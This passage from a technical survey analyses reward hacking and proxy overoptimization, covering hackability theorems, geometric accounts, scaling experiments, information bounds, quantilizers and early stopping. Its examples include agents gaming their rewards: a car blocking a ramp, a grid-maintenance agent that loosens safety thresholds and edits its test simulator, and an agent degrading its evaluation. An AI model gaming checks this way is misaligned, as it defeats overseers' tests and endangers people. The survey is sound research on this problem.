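The proof is simplest for policies that may depend on the past. Suppose two rewards, R̂ and R_O, are unhackable and neither is constant across policies. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p goes from 0 to 1, this mixture's return rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under each reward. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as the mixture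 at some p = α under R̂ and at some p = β under R_O. If α is less than β, choose a value of p between them. The mixture with that p has a higher return than π under R̂ and a lower one under R_O, so the rewards are hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works if α is greater than β. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Only some limits on the agent can change this result. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to R_O. To find one, they change R_O gradually until it reverses the order of some pair of policies. In a finite set, the pair must tie before it reverses. At the first such tie, the new reward gives equal value to two policies that R_O ranks differently, but it has not yet reversed the order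 of any pair.

If there are finitely many states and actions, the policies that pick one action in each state form a finite set. By contrast, considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that rarely randomize, does not help, because both sets still contain every small variation on some policy, so the theorem applies to them. An agent that can carry out only a few distinct behaviors may therefore be safe with a crude proxy, but falling slightly short of optimal does not protect an agent in the same way.

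If a proxy is unhackable on a set of policies, it is also unhackable on any subset of it. An agent that gains new abilities and keeps its old ones can therefore gain opportunities for hacking but cannot lose any.

The theorem does not imply that a hackable proxy will lead to bad behavior, because a perfect maximizer will still behave well if the proxy ranks the right policy first. The definition of hackability also does not account for how much the designer loses. A proxy that is within 0.001 of R_O everywhere is usually hackable, but for rewards between 0 and 1, optimizing it can reduce the designer's return by at most 0.2 percent of the maximum. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but would be wonderful for the designer. Skalse and colleagues admit that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that its proxy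 would not reward that outcome.

According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the definition is too restrictive, and a better one would set a threshold for the designer's return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition as a formula. It starts from a reference policy π_ref and a proxy that is correlated with R_O when the agent follows π_ref. The proxy is hackable if

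J_O(π̂) < J_O(π_ref)

For the can robot, suppose π_ref is "search when high, wait when low", which has a return of 11.8. That policy never searches on a low battery, so the proxy reward, which omits the rescue penalty, matches R_O on everything π_ref does, and the two are perfectly correlated. But the best policy under the proxy has a true return of only 8.75, so the proxy is hackable by this definition as well. If π_ref instead left the robot switched off, with a return of 0, the same outcome would not count as hacking.

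### Why the designer's return can rise and then fall

Unhackability concerns pairs of policies, regardless of the order in which an agent might try them. Karwowski and colleagues instead follow an agent's path as it optimizes its reward, and explain geometrically why the designer's return often rises before it falls.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by their rewards. The frequencies that the environment allows form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in many more than three dimensions. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A reward is a direction in this space, and maximizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

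The error in a proxy is now the angle between two directions. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing any part of each reward that has the same effect on every policy. Potential-based shaping is such a part, so the angle between a shaped reward and the original is zero. They prove that the angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Two dimensions are enough to show what goes wrong at larger angles. Suppose that in an hour the can robot can collect up to 10 new cans, and can also take up to 30 cans back out of the recycling bin and collect them again. The designer gains 1 from each new can and loses ½ for each can collected again. The proxy just counts cans. With x new cans and y repeats,

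R_O = x − ½y and R̂ = x + y

The angle between these directions is about 72 degrees. An agent that starts from zero and always moves in the direction that raises R̂ fastest will increase x and y together:

| Stage | New cans x | Repeats y | R̂ | R_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs out of new cans | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Maximum of the proxy | 10 | 30 | 40 | −5 |

When the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along R̂ also raises R_O. But once the agent runs out of new cans, it has reached a face of the solid and can keep raising R̂ only by moving along that face, which lowers R_O in this example.

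In larger problems the path meets many faces and turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that after each turn the agent moves less directly along R̂, so the next stretch is more likely to lower R_O. A drop in R_O is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. They assume that the agent always takes the steepest route, which real training methods follow only roughly.

The corners are also why a slight change in the proxy can make a large difference. Suppose the proxy gives a weight of w to each repeated can instead of 1. If w is −0.01, a perfect maximizer collects 10 new cans and no repeats, and the designer gets 10. If w is +0.01, it collects all 30 repeats as well, and the designer gets −5. It could choose a policy in between only if w were 0, when it has no preference.

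Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the designer's return falls in small generated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as R_O, and blended the two to make proxies at increasing distances from it. They then raised the *optimization pressure*, which is how far the agent's policy moves from random behavior toward maximizing the proxy. The designer's return dropped at high pressure in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 runs. Random rewards are not much like the ones designers write, so this figure doesn't measure how common the effect is in practice.

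The drop tended to be larger when the angle was larger (correlation 0.29). It was also slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to distant rewards (correlation 0.07). The number of states made no clear difference. A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can use the same geometry to stop the optimization before R_O can fall.

### Early experiments with more capable agents

A year earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse on realistic tasks. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated problems: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the video game *Riverraid*. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters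 as the smallest.

In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the intended objective. In four of those five, performance dropped abruptly at a certain size. One of these drops occurred in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones kept their car stopped on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

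Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. In *Riverraid*, performance on the intended objective improved early in training and then got worse. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score. More accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic task.

In most cases the proxy and the objective were strongly correlated, both early in training and at the end, so a weak connection between them does not explain these results. Testing smaller agents would have given little warning, because a trend that looks good up to some size can reverse at the next. The planner with bonuses in the S-A-B example fails just as abruptly when it looks four steps ahead instead of three.

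Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study misspecification, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on what we assume the designer wants. In the epidemic task, larger networks kept both infections and restrictions low by acting early, and did worse only because the intended objective included a political penalty for imposing rules before people could see a reason for them. In the diabetes task, larger networks gave safer treatment but did worse on the intended objective, which was to save money. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks trained on it generally scored more points in the game too.

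### When capability adds resources

An agent can be more capable because it is better at maximizing its proxy or because it has more resources to spend on everything. Wang and Huang (2026) study the second case in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, using a model adapted from the economics of employment. In the original model, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, workers shift their effort from tasks their employer cannot easily measure to tasks the employer can.

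In Wang and Huang's version, the agent's work has N dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a budget of effort B among the dimensions, and more effort on any dimension improves it at a decreasing rate. The designer values dimension i at wᵢ. The agent behaves as though the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for dimensions that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)wᵢ for the others

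where rᵢ is the reward for quality on a covered dimension, and λ is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent as opposed to the designer's own values.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the designer would like, and that the designer gets less than the best possible result. Take two equally valuable dimensions, with quality equal to the square root of effort. The evaluation covers only one of them, with r = 1, and λ is ½. The agent's weights are then 1 and ½, and it spends 80 percent of its budget on the covered dimension:

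| Budget | Designer's welfare | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 1.5 |

Throughout the part of the model that Wang and Huang analyze fully, both the loss and the designer's welfare grow with the budget. With fixed weights, a larger budget increases effort on every dimension, including the neglected ones. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the resources are fixed, and a better optimizer takes more of them away from whatever the proxy omits.

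Wang and Huang say no alignment researcher should find their assumptions deniable. The five they list as axioms are mild, but the result also depends on their formula for the agent's weights. That formula gives extra weight to the covered dimensions and none to the others, which is close to assuming the conclusion that the others get too little effort. The result shows that some loss is unavoidable in the model but not that the loss is large, and in the example it is 5 percent.

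Wang and Huang also analyze agents that use tools. If each tool adds a dimension of quality and so does each pair of tools that can interact, 10 tools give up to 55 dimensions and 100 tools give up to 5,050. If every pair can interact, an evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool covers 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks toward zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

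Their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit does not follow. It relies on the claim that less coverage always means more distortion, which they attribute to their earlier result, but that result shows only that there is some distortion. Extending the two-dimension example gives a counterexample. If there are 100 equally valuable dimensions and the evaluation still covers one of them with r = 1, the agent achieves 99.5 percent of the best possible welfare, up from 95 percent with two dimensions. This is because the other 99 dimensions have the right weights relative to each other and the one covered dimension draws away little effort. If r also rises to 100, so that the evaluation carries as much total weight as all of the designer's values, the figure drops to 20 percent. The outcome therefore depends on both how much the evaluation covers and how strongly the agent responds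 to what it covers.

Wang and Huang conjecture that the designer's welfare can fall as an agent's capability rises, if the agent can spend part of its budget making its work harder to evaluate. They expect a weak agent to put all of its effort into the work, since the first units of effort are worth the most. Beyond some level of capability, degrading the evaluation might raise the agent's reward more than further work would, and the designer's welfare might then decline for a while as the budget grows. Their proof that such a threshold exists is missing a step, and whether welfare would fall beyond the threshold depends on how sharply the agent's behavior changes there.

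In the two-dimension example, an agent with a budget of 400 that completely ignored the uncovered dimension would still produce welfare of 20, compared with 13.4 from the agent with a budget of 100. The designer would be worse off with the more capable agent only if that agent spent more than half of its budget on degrading the evaluation. Even then, the designer would be no worse off than with no agent at all, because quality in this model cannot fall below zero.

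## How much information a safe reward must carry

To keep a capable agent away from the large errors in its proxy, the designer has to give it enough information about R_O. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues try to measure how much is enough, and they conclude that no designer could supply it for a very capable agent in a complex environment. The amount their theorem requires can be enormous, but it depends heavily on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is.

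### A coding agent on a power grid

The main example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on having few outages and passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and keep passing the tests by modifying the simulator. Both changes raise its reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

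The utility company could correct the reward once someone noticed the failure. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous. If it changed code at random, it would struggle to produce anything the company's engineers would accept.

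### Two reference points

In the model, an *outcome* is everything that will be observed, such as all future prompts, data and logs in the coding example. R_O gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, regardless of which actions led to it. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards *consequentialist*. The agent knows its environment fully and maximizes expected R̂. R_O and the environment are drawn at random, and the agent's performance is its expected R_O averaged over those draws.

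The first reference point is the *contemporary value*, V₀, which is the best performance of any policy chosen with no information about R_O or the environment. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. For the power grid, V₀ is the value of continued human management.

The second is the *primordial value*, V_p, which is the best performance that any reward unrelated to R_O can produce when the agent maximizing it knows its environment perfectly. One such reward is a random neural network that scores camera images. Marklund and colleagues expect V_p to be far below V₀, because a superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to get the images that score highest.

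They then choose a safety threshold, V†, between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic. The threshold must be at least σ_p/2 above V_p, where σ_p is the standard deviation of R_O across the outcomes that the agent with the unrelated reward produces.

### The lower bound

The *mutual information* I(R_O; R̂) measures how many bits of uncertainty about R_O knowing R̂ removes on average. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds R̂ from it, the mutual information cannot exceed k. A lower bound on the mutual information is therefore also a lower bound on the message's length.

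The theorem has three main assumptions. The values that R_O gives to different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Knowing what the agent could bring about reveals nothing about R_O. And R̂ contains no information about the environment beyond what R_O itself reveals. If the agent's performance is at least V†, then

I(R_O; R̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V_p + σ_p/2)

where

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

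The divergence factor, D, measures how much better the agent must do than it would with an unrelated reward. It is zero when a equals b and grows without limit as b approaches zero. The attainability factor is 1/p. In each possible environment, an outcome has a highest probability with which any policy could produce it. Averaging this probability over the environments gives one number for each outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

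### A case with a billion contingencies

Marklund and colleagues also prove the bound for a simple special case that shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe, with an R_O of 1, or unsafe, with an R_O of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, but 90 percent of policies lead to a safe one. On average, a policy chosen at random scores 0.9, and an agent that maximizes an unrelated reward scores 0.001. To meet a threshold of 0.5, the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time.

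If the designer knew which outcomes would be attainable, it would be enough to point to one of them. Identifying a safe outcome when one in a thousand is safe takes about 10 bits. Being right only half the time takes about half as many, and the message saves one more bit because it doesn't have to reveal whether this is one of the times it is right. The formula agrees:

D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

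Now suppose that each outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. We can picture this as sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to fix R̂ without knowing which one. The agent will take the outcome in that group with the highest R̂, so the top outcome in a typical group must be safe half the time. This requires about 4 bits per group. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is about 4 billion bits.

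The designer can't get by with fewer bits by concentrating on some of the groups. Getting half of them exactly right and ignoring the rest would require about 10 bits for each group in that half, or 5 per group overall.

Marklund and colleagues describe the requirement as a contingency plan. The agent goes down a list of safe outcomes until it finds one it can attain, and in this example it would expect to go through about a billion. The general theorem gives a weaker bound than the special case because it adds σ_p/2 to V_p. Here σ_p is about 0.03, which reduces the bound to about 2 billion bits.

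### When the requirement becomes prohibitive

Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, which is easy to store but hard to collect from people. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, and *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that human feedback provides about 1 to 2 bits per comparison. At one bit per comparison and one comparison every ten seconds, collecting four billion bits would take about 5,600 people working full-time for a year, which a large company could afford.

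In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests having an AI system choose between two courses of events and give a short reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. The person could then answer more quickly, but each answer would still convey at most one bit.

Marklund and colleagues' own estimates are much larger. They suppose that specifying one outcome for the coding agent takes terabytes, and that the contingency plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. If the plan had a billion outcomes at a terabyte each, the designer would need to supply about two trillion times as much information as in the example above.

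Most of the difference comes from the divergence factor. By the paper's own derivation, this factor depends on how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long an outcome's full description is. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough, even if describing each outcome takes a terabyte. Identifying a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

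Safe outcomes might be extremely rare, since almost no random arrangement of matter is a working power grid, but the theorem also requires V_p + σ_p/2 to be correspondingly tiny. If the designer's preferences among ruined worlds have a standard deviation of only 0.002, this quantity is at least 0.001, and with a threshold of 0.5 the divergence factor is at most 4 bits. This limits what the theorem guarantees, though the true requirement could be higher.

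The divergence factor also grows slowly. Making the unrelated-reward level a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits, while making attainability a thousand times smaller multiplies the whole requirement by a thousand. With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum is:

| Attainability | Unrelated-reward level of 0.001 | Unrelated-reward level of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 165 bits |
| One in a million | 0.5 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
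| One in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes | 21 million terabytes |

So the requirement is clearly prohibitive only when attainability is far below one in a billion. A stricter threshold makes little difference. Requiring a safe outcome 99 percent of the time, in an environment where blind policies are at least that safe, raises the divergence factor from 4 bits to about 10.

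In the first row of the table, the agent can bring about any outcome, so the designer needs to identify only one good outcome. More power over the world therefore lowers the bound. The large numbers arise when the agent knows exactly what it can and cannot do, but the designer must fix the reward without knowing this.

### What the assumptions rule out

The reward may depend only on outcomes, so the designer cannot reward the agent for how it behaves. Without this restriction, safety would require no information about R_O. The designer could take the policy that achieves V₀, which by definition requires no such information, and reward the agent for following it, as Sorg's R_π does. The agent would then be safe but no more useful than an untrained one. Designers can do better by training an agent to imitate people, which also rewards actions. Marklund and colleagues exclude such objectives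 because people hope superintelligence will do things they don't know how to do. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing which actions would cure it.

The reward also has to be fixed before the agent learns about its environment. In the example, if the agent could first report which group of outcomes was attainable, the designer could reply with about 4 bits instead of preparing 4 billion bits in advance. This is one reason Marklund and colleagues favor updating the reward during use. They also assume that the agent maximizes R̂ perfectly. They prove separately that a sufficiently constrained agent can exceed V₀ even if its proxy carries very little information.

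The assumption of independent rewards is the hardest to accept. Van Roy points out that a chess player's preferences are easy to write down, as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Yet there are far too many possible games to list, and a player can rarely force a particular one because the opponent also chooses moves. If we treated the value of each game as independent of the others, the theorem would require an absurd amount of information to specify this simple rule.

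A safe proxy never needs more bits than a complete description of R_O, since R_O is itself a safe reward. If a one-gigabyte program could compute R_O, 8 billion bits would be enough for any agent in any environment. Independent rewards rule out such a program when there are enough outcomes. The theorem starts from preferences that have no pattern to exploit, so it cannot establish that human preferences are too complex to specify.

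### Grouping similar outcomes

Marklund and colleagues' second theorem relaxes this assumption. It divides the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value under R_O, and the values of different cells are independent. The lower bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. For chess, three cells are enough (wins, losses and draws). A strong player can almost always win against a weak opponent, so the attainability factor is close to 1.

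Marklund and colleagues nevertheless doubt that grouping would help much in the coding example. They argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where chance plays no role and either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are, a cell is as hard to reach as any one of its members. If attainability is one in a billion for single outcomes, it is also one in a billion for cells.

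The requirement falls sharply if outcomes in the same cell are attainable independently of one another. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, a cell with a million outcomes has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an attainable one, and the requirement falls from 4 billion bits to about 4,000. With a billion outcomes per cell, the chance is 63 percent and the requirement is about 6 bits.

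The coding example seems closer to this second case. An outcome includes every prompt users will send, which the agent mostly doesn't control. Two futures in which the grid runs safely but users ask different questions are about equally good, so they belong in the same cell. But if the environment is deterministic and users will ask the same questions whatever the agent does, the agent can attain at most one of the two futures.

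However, the theorem assumes that the agent already knows the cells, and it doesn't count the information needed to describe them. The grid's designer cares whether outages fell because of better maintenance or looser safety thresholds. An agent that puts both cases in the same cell lacks important information about R_O, which someone has to provide.

The theorem also doesn't account for what the agent could learn about one cell from another. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method that relies on such learning. It turns a written task description into a few measurable variables, then uses people's preferences to set their weights. If R_O really were a weighted sum of ten known variables, ten weights of 20 bits each would specify it almost exactly, however many outcomes there were. The difficulty would then be finding the right variables, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell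 showed that a proxy can fail badly when it omits one. Marklund and colleagues leave more general kinds of learning across outcomes to future work.

### Other limits on imperfect proxies

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) counts the states that a proxy gets wrong instead of the bits it carries. Its example is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. A proxy that is correct for the first three but gives the collision a value of 1 will make a strong optimizer crash the trains.

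*Does Reward Specification Matter for Agents with Unbounded Capability?* proves that in any finite world where people's values differ between states but no state has a perfect value of 1, some proxy that is wrong about only one state leads to the worst outcome. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally has to misjudge all of them as well as overrate a bad one, because an optimizer might otherwise choose a perfect state. A junction with 30 switches has more than a billion settings, so a test that allows even one error in a billion could pass a catastrophic proxy.

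This result describes the worst proxy that could pass a test, but does not show that such a proxy is likely. Marklund and colleagues' bound concerns average performance. The railway theorem limits how often the proxy is wrong but not how large its errors can be. If no error could exceed 0.01, a perfect maximizer would choose a setting whose true reward is within 0.02 of the best.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a limit from how much a person can convey in a single piece of feedback. Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, only one of which is right in a given case, and the feedback conveys at most C bits. When any wrong guess costs 1, the average loss is at least

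1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the loss is at least one half. More past examples do not lower this minimum, because the person may want something different in each new case. The feedback needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Marklund and colleagues require much more because their designer has to prepare for every contingency in advance.

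### A revised definition of catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues replace both reference points. They criticize their earlier use of an unrelated goal because it is not obvious what an agent with that goal would do. For example, a robot that maximizes a random score of its camera images might remake the world, or it might hold a picture in front of its camera.

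The new upper reference point is the *baseline value*, V_B, which is the value with no agent and the threshold for harm. If a robot knocks over a vase, the value falls only slightly below V_B, so the definition also needs a lower reference point to provide a scale.

That lower point is the *orthogonal value*, V_⊥. It is the value of a course of events that is independent of R_O and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

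V ≤ ηV_⊥ + (1 − η)V_B

so η measures how much of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value the agent has caused.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one location the designer likes and another the designer dislikes. Human activity has already brought the world near the good location and keeps moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from past progress and 3.7 from expected future progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a location chosen without regard to R_O is as likely to be near the bad location as the good one. An agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has undone half the benefit, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

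Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks, illustrates why this drop is a catastrophe. If a player has spent years building a city, a very short program can destroy it by filling the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. But neither outcome is the one the player would hate most, which for someone with a phobia of spiders might be a city made of giant ones. The orthogonal value is therefore much worse than the baseline but better than what a malicious agent would achieve. Marklund and colleagues argue only informally that every equally short program would be catastrophic, and they admit that someone could invent a programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

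The change does not affect the lower reference point in the first theorem. If the values of all outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, any outcome chosen without regard to R_O has the same expected value, whether a simple program or an agent with an unrelated goal chooses it. In more realistic environments, these expected values can differ. For example, if the robot holds up a picture and leaves everything else alone, V_p is close to V₀, and an agent with a badly wrong reward may do little damage. The orthogonal value would still be low, because a random arrangement of the world would be a disaster.

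## Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

A designer who can't supply enough information for a safe R̂ may instead limit how hard the agent optimizes it, to keep the agent away from situations where R̂ is badly wrong. Most methods limit how far the agent can move from behavior the designer already trusts. They measure that distance in different ways, and their guarantees depend on the measure.

### Gentle pressure on a poor proxy

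Marklund and colleagues, whose lower bound makes a safe reward so expensive for a very capable agent, also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about R_O or the environment. Its value is V₀, the contemporary value. The agent chooses a mixture of policies P to maximize

λ × (expected R̂ under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

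The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log[P(π)/P₀(π)] over policies drawn from P. It is zero when P equals P₀ and grows as P moves away. The number λ is the optimization pressure. Writing Ĵ(π) for a policy's expected proxy reward, the solution is

P_λ(π) = P₀(π) × exp(λĴ(π)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward.

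Suppose P₀ contains three kinds of policy. Half of it is ordinary, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. Another 49.9 percent is good, with 1 on both scales. The remaining 0.1 percent exploits an error and has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 2. The formula gives:

| Pressure λ | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
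| 6 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As optimization pressure increases, the agent first shifts from ordinary policies to good ones, while exploits are still too rare to matter. With more pressure, exploits become more common until they displace all other policies.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance the policies in P₀ differ in true value. Under these assumptions, for any K above zero, some proxy with at most K bits of information about R_O and some pressure λ above zero give the agent an expected value above V₀.

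To prove it, Marklund and colleagues construct the proxy R̂ = ηR_O + w, where η is a small number and w is random noise, drawn separately for each outcome. Making η small makes the information small. With η = 0.01 and a million outcomes, R̂ carries at most about 72 bits. They then calculate how fast the true value changes as λ rises from zero. The slope is the covariance between proxy reward and true value across the policies in P₀, averaged over everything that is uncertain. The noise is independent of R_O, so it contributes nothing on average, and what remains is

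slope at λ = 0: η × (average variance of true value across P₀)

This is positive, so a sufficiently small λ improves on V₀.

The theorem proves that such a proxy and such a pressure exist, but it gives no method for finding them. The argument covers only the first instant of optimization, so it doesn't determine where the peak is or how high, and the gain could be tiny. A designer who cannot write down R_O also cannot write down ηR_O plus noise. The errors in proxies that people write or train have causes and may favor bad policies. If they do so strongly enough to make the covariance negative, even the gentlest pressure does harm.

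### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) limits optimization in a way that bounds the damage without any assumption about the proxy's errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its winnings on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative needs a distribution P over actions that the designer trusts, such as the plans a competent human trader might come up with. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Its probabilities are

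Q(a) = P(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest

If several actions tie at the cutoff, they share the leftover probability, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits in proportion to P. When q is 1, the agent imitates P. As q approaches 0, the agent approaches a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under P.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most P(a)/q for every action,

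E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a) = E_P[c]/q

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions cause it. The quantilizer also gets the most proxy reward possible when no action may have more than 1/q times its trusted probability, because it gives each action the maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1.

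Suppose the trader's plans earn between $0 and $100,000, spread evenly, except that one plan in a million earns slightly more by crashing the market, which costs everyone else a billion dollars. The trader's expected cost to others is $1,000 per plan. The crash plan is at the top of the ranking, so the bound holds with equality:

| Fraction q | Expected profit | Expected cost to others | Profit minus cost |
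|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the trader) | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.1 | $95,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.01 | $99,500 | $100,000 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $99,950 | $1,000,000 | −$900,050 |

A maximizer would crash the market every time. With q = 0.1, the agent captures most of the available profit at a modest risk, while smaller fractions add little profit and a lot of risk. A designer who didn't know the expected cost under P could not calculate the best fraction.

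*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any individual apple. The survey also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behavior is one candidate, but a human trader's plans, for example, are safe partly because a person carries them out and can notice when something goes wrong.

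The bound applies to whatever the agent samples, which matters when it acts repeatedly. Suppose a crash requires six particular trades in a row, and the trader makes each with probability 0.1, so the whole sequence has probability one in a million. If the proxy ranks these trades first, an agent that quantilizes each trade separately with q = 0.1 will make all six every time. This raises the risk of a crash a millionfold, whereas quantilizing over complete plans with the same q would raise it at most tenfold. To keep the lower bound on risk for a long-lived agent, the designer needs a trusted distribution over very long plans.

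### Early stopping with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law geometrically, treating a reward as a direction and the set of possible policies as a solid with flat faces. From this they derive a rule for when to stop optimizing. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between R̂ and R_O, but it doesn't require a trusted distribution.

Suppose the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Then it is moving at an angle of at most φ + θ to the designer's. Movement at less than 90 degrees to a direction makes progress along it, so R_O must be rising whenever

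φ + θ < 90°

The angle φ starts at zero and grows each time the agent runs into a face and has to turn. The designer stops the optimization at the first turn where the sum reaches 90 degrees, because beyond that point some objective consistent with the designer's information could start to fall.

In the example of the robot that can take cans back out of the recycling bin, the angle between R̂ and R_O is about 72 degrees. While the robot is finding new cans, φ is zero, so the rule allows it to continue. When the new cans run out, the robot can increase its proxy reward only by collecting old ones again, and φ rises to 45 degrees. The two angles then add up to 117 degrees, so the designer stops the robot at a true return of 5, instead of the −5 it would have reached. A robot optimizing R_O would have earned 10.

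The rule can also stop an agent that should have continued. If the designer actually valued each repeated can at +½, the true angle would be about 18 degrees, and running to the end would yield 25. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 72 degrees would stop the agent at 15, and would need better information about R_O to get the other 10. In practice it may be hard to justify any limit on the angle, since the errors that matter may not appear in data from ordinary behavior.

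### Overoptimization curves

Designers of language models usually find the stopping point by experiment. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as R_O and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies.

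They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The improvement in the true score followed these curves closely:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

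The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

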